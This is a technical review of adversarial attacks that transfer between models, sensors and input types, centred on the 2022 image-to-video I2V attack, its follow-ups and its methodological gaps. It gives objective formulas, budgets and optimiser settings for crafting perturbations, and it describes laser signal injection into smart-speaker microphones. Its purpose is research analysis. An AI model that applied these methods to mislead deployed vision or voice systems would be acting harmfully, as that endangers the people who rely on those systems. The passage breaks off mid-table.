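# Cross-modal adversarial transfer between sensors and between image and video classifiers: evidence and limits

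## Perturbations, transfer and input modalities

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually a small one, that an attacker makes to an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, a radar return or anything else the model accepts. Perturbations often work on models other than the one used to compute them, which researchers call transfer. Cross-modal transfer is the harder case in which the second model also takes a different kind of input, such as video instead of still images, or thermal camera images instead of ordinary photographs.

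Adversarial inputs are older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, mentions 2004 work on fooling linear spam filters. It gives 2013 as the date of the discovery that gradient-based optimisation can produce adversarial inputs for neural networks.

### Computing a perturbation

Suppose a classifier f takes an array of numbers x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and that the correct label is y. A loss function L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model; an attack raises it by adjusting the input. In the form that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use for image attacks, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that will

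maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

ε is the perturbation budget. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a budget of 16 means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 16. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 16/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the attacker more generally, as choosing from a set of allowed perturbations. This description also covers a printed patch, which changes a few pixels a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged.

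A toy example shows how tiny changes can flip a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products to get a score, and answers "cat" if the score is above zero. A photograph scores +50. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 2, which shifts the score by only 0.02. But an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the score. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 200, to −150, and the answer flips. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 2.

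In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why small perturbations can mislead linear models. If each of n inputs changes by up to ε and the average weight has size m, the score can move by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets bigger. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda a gibbon, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Iterative attacks repeat the step many times with smaller moves,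 bringing the result back within the perturbation budget whenever it exceeds it.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. The distinction matters when a model distinguishes between many similar classes, because mistaking one breed of sled dog for another is a much less interesting failure than mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

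### Surrogates, targets and success rates

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, which are needed to compute a gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and can either send the model many queries and learn from its answers, or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the first. The model the attacker has is called the surrogate (or "substitute" or "source"), and the model the attacker wants to mislead is the target (or "victim"). In an early demonstration, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), attackers trained surrogates with only 800 queries to each target, then made Amazon's commercial classifier err on 96.19% of the adversarial inputs and Google's on 88.94%.

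Adversarial examples often fail to transfer even between two models that take the same photographs. Wang and colleagues ran a basic iterative attack with a budget of 16 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% against another convolutional network, and 7.5% against a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. GRA, a later method in their benchmark, raised the success rate against the vision transformer to 46.3%. Any cross-modal result should be compared with these numbers, because some of the drop in success between models is unrelated to the kind of input.

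These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of tested inputs on which the attack causes the error it aims at. Studies differ in which inputs they count. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every adversarial image that the target misclassifies. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only images that the target classified correctly beforehand. If a target misclassifies 20 of 100 images both before and after the attack, and the attack makes it misclassify 8 of the other 80, the ASR is 28% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

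The choice of surrogate can matter even more. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces and attacked each one with perturbations computed on the others, under a budget of 8. Averaged over surrogates, one attack succeeded on 7.21% of images and another on 19.52%. They then excluded surrogates that shared the target's network design or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. When they counted an image as a success if either attack from any remaining surrogate worked, the mean rose to 64.48%. An attacker would need many attempts or luck to reach that figure, but a low average is still weak evidence that a target is safe.

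### From scene to model

In all of these experiments the attacker edited the data directly. A deployed system gets its data from the world, along a path with five stages:

scene → physical signal → sensor → digital array → model

Light, heat radiation, radio waves or sound travels from the scene to the sensor. The sensor converts the signal into an electrical quantity, usually a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns that into numbers. Software arranges the numbers into an array and passes it to the model.

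A digital attack enters at the fourth stage and changes the array. A physical attack normally enters at the first. For example, the attacker puts a sticker on a road sign or wears a printed shirt, and the sensor records it. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) call digital attacks "on-signal" and leave them out of their survey, on the grounds that anyone able to edit a vehicle's captured data already has complete access to the system. Such access is not purely hypothetical, since *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, includes a method that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes them.

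The steps that turn a physical scene into a pixel array can destroy a perturbation. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the same classifier. With a perturbation budget of 16, a one-step attack was about as effective on the photographs (36.4% accuracy) as on the digital images (36.3%). An iterative targeted attack was much stronger on the digital images, reducing accuracy to 1.0%, but accuracy on the photographs was 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

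In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed digital perturbations from both one-step and iterative attacks, and the classifier recognised the photographed images correctly. When the attack computed its loss from what the camera would record, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. A digital success rate therefore poorly predicts the physical one, even with a single camera and a single model.

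### Two meanings of modality

Researchers use "modality" to mean either the format of the data or the physical quantity that the sensor measures. NIST's taxonomy classifies by format, with modalities such as image, text, audio and video, and it puts lidar, infrared and synthetic aperture radar under "image". Modas and colleagues classify by sensor, with separate categories for ultrasound, radar, GPS, lidar and cameras.

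Two inputs can differ in one of these senses but not the other. A colour image is an array of height × width × 3 colour channels. A video adds a fourth dimension, the number of frames, so a model that processes video needs a different structure from one that processes stills, even though the same camera can record both. A camera records light and a sonar records pressure waves in water, but sonar software often draws the echoes as a picture, which an image classifier can then process.

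By the quantity they measure, the main sensors fall into an electromagnetic family and a mechanical one.

| Sensor | What it measures | Family | Common data format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Light from the scene | Electromagnetic | Image or video |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Electromagnetic | Image or video |
| Lidar | Reflections of its own laser light | Electromagnetic | Set of points in space |
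| Radar | Reflections of its own radio waves | Electromagnetic | Distance and speed map, or image |
| Microphone | Pressure waves in air | Mechanical | Waveform |
| Sonar | Pressure waves in water | Mechanical | Waveform or image |
| Ultrasound sensor | Echoes too high-pitched to hear | Mechanical | Distance reading or image |
| Accelerometer | Acceleration and vibration | Mechanical | Waveform |
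| Seismic sensor | Movement of the ground | Mechanical | Waveform |
| Touch sensor | Contact force or pressure | Mechanical | Single reading or pressure map |

"Mechanical" here describes what these devices measure, since they all produce an electrical output. In the small microphones in phones and smart speakers, sound bends a thin membrane, which changes the capacitance between the membrane and a fixed plate, and a circuit turns that change into a voltage.

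### Transfer, joint design and signal injection

The label "cross-modal" also covers attacks that work in quite different ways. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations on image classifiers, one video frame at a time, then reassembled the frames and gave the clips to video classifiers that had not been used to compute the perturbations. This is transfer, because the perturbation carries over unchanged and the attacker needs no access to the target model.

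Other researchers have made patches and clothing that hide a person from visible and thermal cameras at once. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) also describe these attacks as cross-modal, but note that the designers optimise for both channels together. The attacks show that one object can defeat two sensors, which may be all that a person guarding a building needs to know, but they don't show that a pattern made for the visible camera alone would affect the thermal one. Dela Cruz and colleagues also warn that success on colour images may be weak evidence of success against a system that combines colour and thermal images.

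Signal injection attacks the sensor itself by driving it with a form of energy it was not built to measure. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that microphones respond to laser light of varying brightness as if it were sound, and they used this to silently send voice commands to smart speakers from up to 110 metres away. The speech recogniser correctly processed the signal it received, but that signal didn't correspond to any sound in the room. The attack did not transfer a perturbation from a vision model to a speech model. Sensing elements cannot tell a legitimate stimulus from a fake one, and *Sensor Security* (2022) treats this as the root of all such attacks.

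The boundary of this last category is slightly unclear. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) includes signals of the right physical type but outside the intended range, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone meant for speech. It excludes changes to the measured quantity itself, such as heating a thermometer with a flame. It also excludes fake echoes sent to a lidar or radar, because these are the kind of signal the sensor is supposed to receive.

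### The sensor condition and the model condition

Suppose an attacker changes a scene to mislead a model that uses one sensor. The same change can mislead a second model that uses a different sensor only if two conditions hold.

For an attack to transfer between sensors, the physical change must alter what the second sensor records by more than that sensor's ordinary noise. If a printed pattern doesn't show up in the thermal image, it can't mislead the thermal model, because the model receives the same input as before. Whether the pattern shows up depends on the wavelengths and materials involved.

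The model condition is that the recorded change pushes the second model towards an error. A patch could meet the sensor condition but not this one if it showed up in a thermal image as a plain warm rectangle without causing the classifier to make an error. The second model has to be sensitive in roughly the direction of the recorded change, which is more likely when the two models have learned similar features.

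It helps to know which condition failed, because a better surrogate or optimisation method may fix an attack that fails the model condition, but neither will work if the second sensor doesn't record the perturbation.

Image-to-video experiments test only the model condition. Wei and colleagues added their perturbations digitally, with a budget of 16, to clips that all their video models had classified correctly. The video models received the same pixel values as the image model, with no second sensor in between that could lose the perturbation. The average success rates, which reached 77.88% on one dataset, therefore measure how well a perturbation transfers between model structures and do not depend on what light and sound physically have in common.

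## The 2022 image-to-video experiment

Wei and colleagues presented the image-to-video attack introduced above at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2022. Earlier attackers had used an image model to get a rough perturbation, then refined it by querying the video model. The new attack does not query the video model. Wei and colleagues called it Image To Video (I2V), and they called a version that uses several image models together ENS-I2V. Later image-to-video attacks build on I2V or use it as a baseline.

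### How I2V changes a frame

The usual attack raises the model's loss, and computing the loss requires a correct label. The image models in this experiment were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with objects and animals. Video datasets label actions, such as "blowing glass" or "moving furniture". ImageNet has no matching labels, so the attacker cannot compute the usual loss on a video frame.

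I2V gets around this by ignoring the image model's answer and attacking its features. An image classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new array, and researchers call the entries of that array features. Write g(x) for the features that a chosen middle layer produces from an image x. For each frame x of the video, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that will

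minimise CosSim(g(x + δ), g(x)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

CosSim is the cosine similarity of two arrays, a·b / (|a| × |b|). It compares their patterns and ignores their overall strength. If a clean frame produces the features (3, 0, 4, 0), their cosine similarity is 1 with (6, 0, 8, 0), 0.96 with (4, 0, 3, 0), and 0 with (0, 5, 0, 2). The features in these layers are never negative, so the lowest possible value is 0, which the perturbation can reach only by switching off every feature that was active in the clean frame.

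Wei and colleagues explain why this should cause errors by considering how an image classifier scores each class. It multiplies the last layer's features by that class's weights and adds up the products. If the classifier recognises an image correctly, the features line up well with the right class's weights, so turning the features away lowers that class's score. This argument covers only the last layer of the image model, but I2V attacks a middle layer and is meant to mislead a video model. It works only if the video model's features turn away too, which is the model condition in another form.

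For each frame, the attacker first changes every pixel value by 0.01 on the 0 to 255 scale. Starting with no change would fail because the cosine similarity would be at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero. Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, then adjusts the perturbation over 60 steps. The step size is 0.005 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.3 colour levels, so a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction can reach the limit of 16 in about 13 steps. The attacker then cuts any change larger than 16 back to 16. Once every frame is done, the attacker puts the frames back in their original order.

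This procedure does not use motion. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels contains about 4.8 million colour values, and I2V treats it as 32 separate problems of about 150,000 values each.

ENS-I2V minimises the sum of the cosine similarities from several image models, so that a single perturbation has to disturb all of them. Such a perturbation is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one model.

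Wei and colleagues tried layers at four depths in each image model, and in every case the second or third worked better than the first or last. They did not test why. Perhaps later layers can still correct a disturbance in the earliest features, while the deepest features are too specific to ImageNet's classes to have close counterparts in a video model.

### Models and clips

The four image models were AlexNet, VGG-16, SqueezeNet 1.1 and ResNet-101. All are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. The six video models came from three designs, each built on a 3D version of ResNet whose filters also extend over time:

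- Non-local (NL) networks add operations that relate distant positions and frames to each other.
- SlowFast networks have two pathways, one for appearance at a low frame rate and one for motion at a high frame rate.
- Temporal Pyramid Networks (TPN) combine features from several depths to recognise actions that happen at different speeds.

Wei and colleagues used two versions of each design, one built on a 50-layer ResNet and one on a 101-layer ResNet. "TPN-50" below means the 50-layer version of TPN.

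They tested the models on two datasets of short, labelled videos: Kinetics-400, which has about 240,000 videos of 400 human actions, and UCF-101, which has 13,320 videos of 101 actions. From each class they randomly took one clip that all six models classified correctly, which gave 400 and 101 clips. Because every model classified these clips correctly before the attack, the two definitions of attack success rate described earlier give the same number here. This selection may make the attack look slightly weaker than it is. The six models classify only 75% to 80% of Kinetics-400 validation videos correctly, so a clip that all six get right is probably an easy one, and it may take more disturbance to make a model misclassify an easy clip.

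The Kinetics-400 target models were almost certainly public ones from the GluonCV software library, although Wei and colleagues write that they trained the video models from scratch on Kinetics-400, then fine-tuned them on UCF-101. Their six Kinetics-400 accuracies match, to two decimal places, those listed for GluonCV's models in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020). Wei, Chen and colleagues also attacked the same six networks in a 2022 companion paper, *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, and the code released with that paper loads GluonCV's pretrained weights.

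The survey lists GluonCV's non-local models as pretrained on ImageNet, the dataset used to train all four image models used as surrogates. If that is correct, two of the six targets shared training data with the surrogates. Those two were the hardest to mislead on Kinetics-400, although shared training data would be expected to make them the easiest.

### Success rates

The headline averages, 77.88% on Kinetics-400 and 65.68% on UCF-101, are for the four-model ensemble. The table gives each surrogate's average success over the six video models, calculated from the results Wei and colleagues report for each target. It also includes their baseline, dispersion reduction, an older attack that makes an image model's features more uniform by lowering their standard deviation. Dispersion reduction was designed to transfer between tasks, and Wei and colleagues adapted it to video.

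| Surrogate | I2V, Kinetics-400 | Dispersion reduction, Kinetics-400 | I2V, UCF-101 | Dispersion reduction, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.2% | 34.7% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| VGG-16 | 55.3% | 27.5% | 35.8% | 17.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 54.3% | 28.2% | 38.6% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.0% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 20.3% |
| All four (ENS-I2V) | 77.9% | – | 65.7% | – |

ResNet-101 alone achieves most of the ensemble's success. Adding the other three models gains about 3 points on Kinetics-400 and 4 on UCF-101. An attacker who chose SqueezeNet instead of ResNet-101 would have done more than 20 points worse on either dataset.

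Wei and colleagues suggest that ResNet-101 was the best surrogate because its features are closer to those of the six target video models, which are also ResNets. That is plausible, but the experiment included no video models from other families, so it doesn't show how much of ResNet-101's advantage would remain against them.

The averages also hide large differences between targets:

| Video model | ResNet-101, Kinetics-400 | Ensemble, Kinetics-400 | ResNet-101, UCF-101 | Ensemble, UCF-101 |
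|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-50 | 64.50% | 72.25% | 60.39% | 76.23% |
| NL-101 | 56.25% | 65.00% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| SlowFast-50 | 77.00% | 76.50% | 57.42% | 62.37% |
| SlowFast-101 | 74.75% | 79.75% | 50.49% | 56.43% |
| TPN-50 | 90.25% | 88.00% | 71.28% | 75.24% |
| TPN-101 | 87.25% | 85.75% | 61.38% | 52.47% |

On Kinetics-400, the ensemble's success rate ranged from 65% to 88%. The two TPN models were the most accurate on clean video and also the easiest to mislead. On UCF-101, however, the non-local models were the most vulnerable on average, and TPN-101 was the least vulnerable model. The results therefore don't support calling any of the three designs the most robust to this attack.

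Adding surrogates did not always help. On Kinetics-400, the ensemble did slightly worse than ResNet-101 alone against three of the six targets and gained most against the non-local models. On UCF-101, it did 9 points worse against TPN-101.

Some of these differences are within sampling error. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen clips, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a single target, this is about 2 percentage points with 400 clips and about 5 with 101. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a UCF-101 result of 62% is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 71%. Averaging over six targets reduces the error less than six independent samples would, because all six targets received the same clips. The 23-point gap between the two TPN models on UCF-101 is too large to be due to chance alone, but the 1.5-point gap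 between ResNet-101 and the ensemble against TPN-101 on Kinetics-400 is within sampling error.

Success was lower on UCF-101 with every surrogate. The number of classes may partly explain this. For each video, there are 399 wrong classes in Kinetics-400, some of them very close to the right one, but only 100 in UCF-101. The UCF-101 models are also more accurate, at 81% to 90%. Wei and colleagues did not separate these effects.

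### Image surrogates against video surrogates

One would expect an attacker with a video model to do better than one with only an image model. Wei and colleagues' supplement gives results for ten attacks computed on one of the three larger video models and tested on the four video models of a different design. The next table shows the best of the ten in each case. Its last two columns average the image-based results over the same four targets, because the headline averages cover all six.

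| Video surrogate | Dataset | Best attack on the video surrogate | I2V with ResNet-101 | ENS-I2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-101 | Kinetics-400 | 44.6% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| SlowFast-101 | Kinetics-400 | 50.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% |
| TPN-101 | Kinetics-400 | 62.6% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| NL-101 | UCF-101 | 33.4% | 60.1% | 61.6% |
| SlowFast-101 | UCF-101 | 42.6% | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| TPN-101 | UCF-101 | 57.7% | 59.9% | 66.6% |

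In the paper's most surprising result, attacks using a single image model beat attacks using a single video model in all six rows, although two of the leads are small. Wei and colleagues call the comparison unfair to their method, I2V, because the other attacks had access to a video model. The comparison also favored I2V in one way, because they had tuned it for these targets and had not done the same for most of the other attacks.

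The researchers then strengthened the video-based attacks with ILAF, a fine-tuning procedure that keeps the general direction of a finished perturbation and increases the disturbance it causes in the surrogate's features. With ILAF, attacks computed on TPN-101 overtook the image ensemble on Kinetics-400, but the ensemble stayed ahead in the other five cases.

Wei and colleagues attribute the exception to motion. They argue that Kinetics-400 contains more motion than UCF-101 and that TPN-101 captures it better than the other networks, so a perturbation computed on TPN-101 can disrupt cues that an image model lacks.

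Their companion paper makes it harder to accept that TPN-101 is a good surrogate because it captures motion so well. The paper introduced an attack called temporal translation, which averages gradients over copies of the clip shifted forwards and backwards in time, so that the perturbation depends less on the timing patterns of one surrogate. In the supplement's Kinetics-400 results, this attack reached 44.62% with NL-101 as surrogate, compared with 10.93% for a basic iterative attack. With TPN-101 it reached only 20.31%, compared with 18.37%. Wei and colleagues concluded that TPN-101 was less sensitive to temporal patterns than the other models. It may simply be a better surrogate in general, since all the other attacks in the supplement also transferred best from it, on both datasets.

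The companion paper may help explain why image surrogates do so well. It ranked the frames of 400 clips by importance, blanking out one frame at a time and recording how much each video model's loss changed. The rankings correlated at only 0.06 to 0.13 between models of different designs, and at only 0.19 to 0.28 between two sizes of the same design. If a perturbation computed on a video model works mainly through the frames that matter to that model, much of it will have little effect on another model. I2V perturbs every frame separately, so it cannot overfit to the frames that one video model relies on. These experiments did not test this explanation, but it fits the results.

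### Feature similarity

Wei and colleagues offer three measurements to show why the transfer works. All three are weaker than they look.

The first analysis compares features directly. Wei and colleagues passed 400 Kinetics-400 videos through the image and video models, averaged the features, and computed the cosine similarity between the two kinds of model. In the second, third and fourth blocks of the video networks, the similarity for clean videos ranged from 0.07 to 0.38, and ResNet-101 consistently scored highest of the four image models. Adversarial versions of the videos gave almost the same values. Wei and colleagues describe the features as similar "to a certain extent".

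A value of 0.38 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Features that are never negative cannot have a negative cosine similarity, so two unrelated arrays will usually score above zero. Two long arrays of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The order of features in a layer is also arbitrary, so the fifth feature in AlexNet has no particular connection with the fifth feature in a TPN, even if both networks have learned to detect the same edges. Comparing them entry by entry could therefore miss a real resemblance or suggest a false one. The fact that ResNet-101 ranks first among the image models is more informative than the values themselves, because it agrees with the attack results.

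In the second measurement, Wei and colleagues tracked an attack over its 60 steps. At each step they computed how similar the perturbed video's features were to the clean video's, in both the image model and the video model. The two similarities had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 for SlowFast-101 and TPN-101, and close to 1 for NL-101. So as the attack pushed the image model's features away from their clean values, the video model's features moved away too.

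This is the right thing to measure, but correlation is a poor way to summarise it. Both curves start at 1 and fall as the perturbation grows, and two falling curves will correlate strongly even if one drops to 0.1 and the other only to 0.9. Random noise of increasing strength would probably also produce a high correlation. The size of the drop in the video model would be more informative about the attack than the correlation.

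The third measurement reversed the direction, using a perturbation computed on the video model NL-101. The perturbation changed the average strength of many of the 2,048 features in the last layer before classification, in both NL-101 and the image model ResNet-101. This shows that a perturbation computed on a video model can affect the deep layers of an image model. Whether it does so more than any other perturbation of the same size remains open.

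### No random-noise control

The most important gap in the experiment is that neither the paper nor its supplement reports how often the video models misclassify the same clips under random noise with a budget of 16. If random noise alone caused, for example, 30% of clips to be misclassified, the 77.88% would still be a strong result, but much of it would reflect the fragility of the video models. Only the rest would be evidence that a perturbation carries over from images to video.

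Other results in the paper partly answer this. The basic iterative attack, computed on video models and tested on other video models with the same budget, succeeded on only 11% to 18% of Kinetics-400 clips. Changing pixel values by up to 16 therefore does not always make the models fail.

But the budget limits only the largest allowed change, and two attacks with the same budget can differ considerably in their average change. The one-step fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel value by the full 16, whereas the ten small steps of an iterative attack partly cancel out and leave many values closer to their originals. On Kinetics-400 the one-step method reached 41% to 59%, several times the rate of the iterative attack. Wei and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the iterative attack adapts too closely to its surrogate. The size of the one-step perturbation could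 also contribute, and a test with random changes of +16 or −16 would have distinguished the two explanations.

Dispersion reduction is the closest thing to a control. Wei and colleagues ran it on the same image models as I2V, with the same budget and settings. With ResNet-101, it succeeded on 41.4% of Kinetics-400 clips and 20.3% of UCF-101 clips, compared with 75.0% and 62.0% for I2V. The gap of 34 to 42 points comes from how each attack changes the image model's features, because little else differed. This is good evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters and that information from an image model helps to find it. The gap is only a rough estimate of the effect, because the settings were chosen for I2V and might not have suited dispersion reduction.

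Wei and colleagues also chose the step size, the number of steps and the layers by measuring success against the same Kinetics-400 video models that they report results for. An attacker without access to the target could not do this. The researchers compared only four layers per image model and a modest range of other settings, so the tuning probably did not raise the success rates much. The UCF-101 average of 65.68% is still more trustworthy than the Kinetics-400 average, because they reused the settings on UCF-101 without adjusting them again. However, the UCF-101 targets were fine-tuned versions of the Kinetics-400 models.

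### Limits of the design

The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. In the paper's example, a video model labels a clip of someone catching or throwing a baseball as "abseiling", but Kinetics-400's class for catching or throwing a softball would have counted equally. The published success rates don't separate absurd mistakes from near misses, or show whether an attacker could choose the wrong label in advance.

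The experiment did not use a camera, and the printing experiments described earlier show that subtle digital perturbations often do not survive being photographed. An attacker would also need to control every frame of the clip. The perturbations can be inconsistent from one frame to the next, whereas a printed pattern would stay fixed to an object as it moved. The companion paper suggests that a defender could look for this inconsistency, but it does not test the idea on either attack.

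Wei and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible and show still frames from four clips as evidence, but they report no test with viewers. A change of up to 16 levels can be visible on a smooth background, and a pattern that varies between frames may be easier to notice in a playing video than in a still.

The datasets make image-to-video transfer easier than it might be elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* notes that a single frame is enough to recognise most actions in most datasets of this kind. A swimming pool is a strong hint that someone is swimming. In the survey's comparison of GluonCV models, a network that processes frames as separate images reached 70.88% accuracy on Kinetics-400, and a comparable network with 3D filters reached 74.87%. If video models get most of their accuracy from how individual frames look, it is less surprising that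 an attack on individual frames misleads them. The result may not hold for a task that depends on movement, such as telling whether someone is opening or closing a door.

The video models are also old. The non-local network dates from 2018, SlowFast from 2019 and TPN from 2020. All three are convolutional networks, as are the four image models, so the experiment tests transfer from images to video but barely tests transfer between different kinds of network, which can be harder. In the image benchmark described earlier, a basic attack computed on a ResNet transferred far worse to a vision transformer than to another convolutional network.

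## Later image-to-video experiments

A second research group, Wang, Guo and Wang (2023), repeated the I2V test in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* and found almost the same averages. They ran the released I2V code against the same six video networks, with the same budget and rule for choosing clips. The four-model ensemble succeeded on average on 78.83% of Kinetics-400 clips and 68.16% of UCF-101 clips, compared with 77.88% and 65.68% in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

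Adding three more surrogates to ResNet-101 lowered success against TPN-101 on UCF-101 by 9 points in the 2022 experiment but raised it by 2 points in the repeat, so the original drop was probably chance. The repeat also lacks a random-noise control, which was the main gap in the 2022 experiment.

### Blending and separating frames

I2V treats each frame as a separate image. Wang, Guo and Wang added two terms that make the frames interact. For the first, the attacker averages two randomly chosen frames and adjusts their perturbations to move the image model's features for the perturbed average away from those for the clean average. The second term lowers the similarity between the features of consecutive perturbed frames. Neighbouring frames normally look alike, and video models use this continuity to follow movement.

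An image model can guide the second term because image and video models give largely consistent measures of how similar neighbouring frames are. Over 400 Kinetics-400 clips, the similarities from the four image models correlated with those from TPN-101 at 0.91 to 0.997, and ResNet-101 had the highest correlation. These correlations are more informative than those in the 2022 experiment because no attack is lowering both quantities at once.

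With both terms, the ensemble reached 82.29% on Kinetics-400 and 72.61% on UCF-101, about 3.5 and 4.5 points more than plain I2V in the same study. Most of the gain probably did not come from motion. Averaged over the four surrogates, blending alone added 4.9 points on Kinetics-400 and 4.4 on UCF-101, while separating neighbouring frames alone added about 1 and 3. Blending ignores frame order, so it supplies no information about motion. It may help because it gives the attack more varied images to work on.

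The choice of image model mattered more than either term. With DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the 2022 experiment, plain I2V reached 81.69% on Kinetics-400, and the two new terms together added only 2.3 points. ResNet-101 reached 75.79% over all six targets, and 68.56% over the four that are not TPNs. Wei and colleagues had suggested that ResNet-101 worked best because the targets are also ResNets. DenseNet-121's result weakens that explanation, although DenseNets also have shortcut connections between layers.

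In a 2024 journal extension, Wei and colleagues made the ensemble of image models adaptive. Better weighting addresses the uneven quality of these surrogates, but it does not by itself add the time dimension they lack.

### One perturbation for every clip

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each clip, so the attacker needs the clip in advance. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any input. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) made one for video without using any video. They computed a 32-frame pattern with a perturbation budget of 16, using an image model and ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

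Write δₙ for frame n of the pattern and g for the image model's features. Leaving out some random noise that Kim and colleagues add to the clean photographs to reduce overfitting, the attacker looks for the pattern that will

minimise CosSim(g(x), g(x + δₙ)) + Σⱼ CosSim(g(x + δₙ), g(x + δₙ₊ⱼ)), with j = −2, −1, 1 and 2.

The first part is the I2V loss. The second adds neighbouring frames of the pattern to the same photograph and pushes the resulting features apart, so that even a motionless scene's features change from frame to frame.

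With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, this pattern scored 79.31% on Kinetics-400 and 51.96% on UCF-101. A universal version of I2V, which has neither the second part nor the added noise, scored 65.90% and 30.48%. Kim and colleagues also tried using the same amount of computation for more noise instead of for separating frames. This helped much less, so the benefit of separating frames does not come from the extra computation alone.

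These rates are not directly comparable with the I2V rates. Kim and colleagues define success as the rate at which the target misclassifies perturbed clips, and they don't mention excluding clips the target already misclassified. Their Kinetics-400 models misclassify 28.6% of clean clips on average, and their UCF-101 models 9.6%. The weakest attacks in their comparison suggest that these errors count as successes. For example, one had a success rate of 8.17% against TPN-50 on UCF-101, close to that model's 8.3% error rate on clean clips. If the rates cover all clips, the new pattern cut average accuracy from 71.4% to 20.7% on Kinetics-400 and from 90.4% to 48.0% on UCF-101.

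The pattern does not have to match how people or objects in the clip move. Kim and colleagues repeated the 32 frames to cover 64-frame clips. In a separate test, they shifted the pattern by one to eight frames, which made little difference. Even two alternating frames worked comparably well. The attack seems to exploit the video models' sensitivity to artificial change between frames.

Agreement between these studies is weak evidence about other video models. Kim and colleagues downloaded their Kinetics-400 models from GluonCV and their UCF-101 models from the I2V repository, so they attacked much the same networks as the earlier work.

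Later researchers have taken up both ideas. *GCMA* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses a generative method for image-to-video attacks, and *A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation* (Zhang, Sun and Fang, 2026) uses one to produce universal perturbations. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) also breaks the continuity between frames, but its surrogate is a video model, so it tests transfer between video models.

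### Temporal prompts in image transformers

The 2022 experiment used only convolutional networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) used vision transformers as surrogates. These networks cut a picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The targets included TimeSformer, a video transformer, and ResNet3D, a convolutional network.

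Naseer and colleagues left the image model's parameters unchanged and gave it extra tokens that carry information about time. A small added network processes eight frames together and condenses each into one token, which they call a temporal prompt. The image model then processes these eight tokens alongside the ordinary patches of one randomly chosen frame. They trained only the added parts on labelled videos until the combined model could recognise actions. The attack raises this model's loss on the video's label and pushes the image features away from their clean values.

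They attack 1,500 clips per dataset with a budget of 16 and report the accuracy that remains. The next table gives results for an iterative attack that randomly resizes its input, using their best surrogate, DINO, which was trained on ImageNet images without labels.

| Target and dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack without prompts | Attack with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
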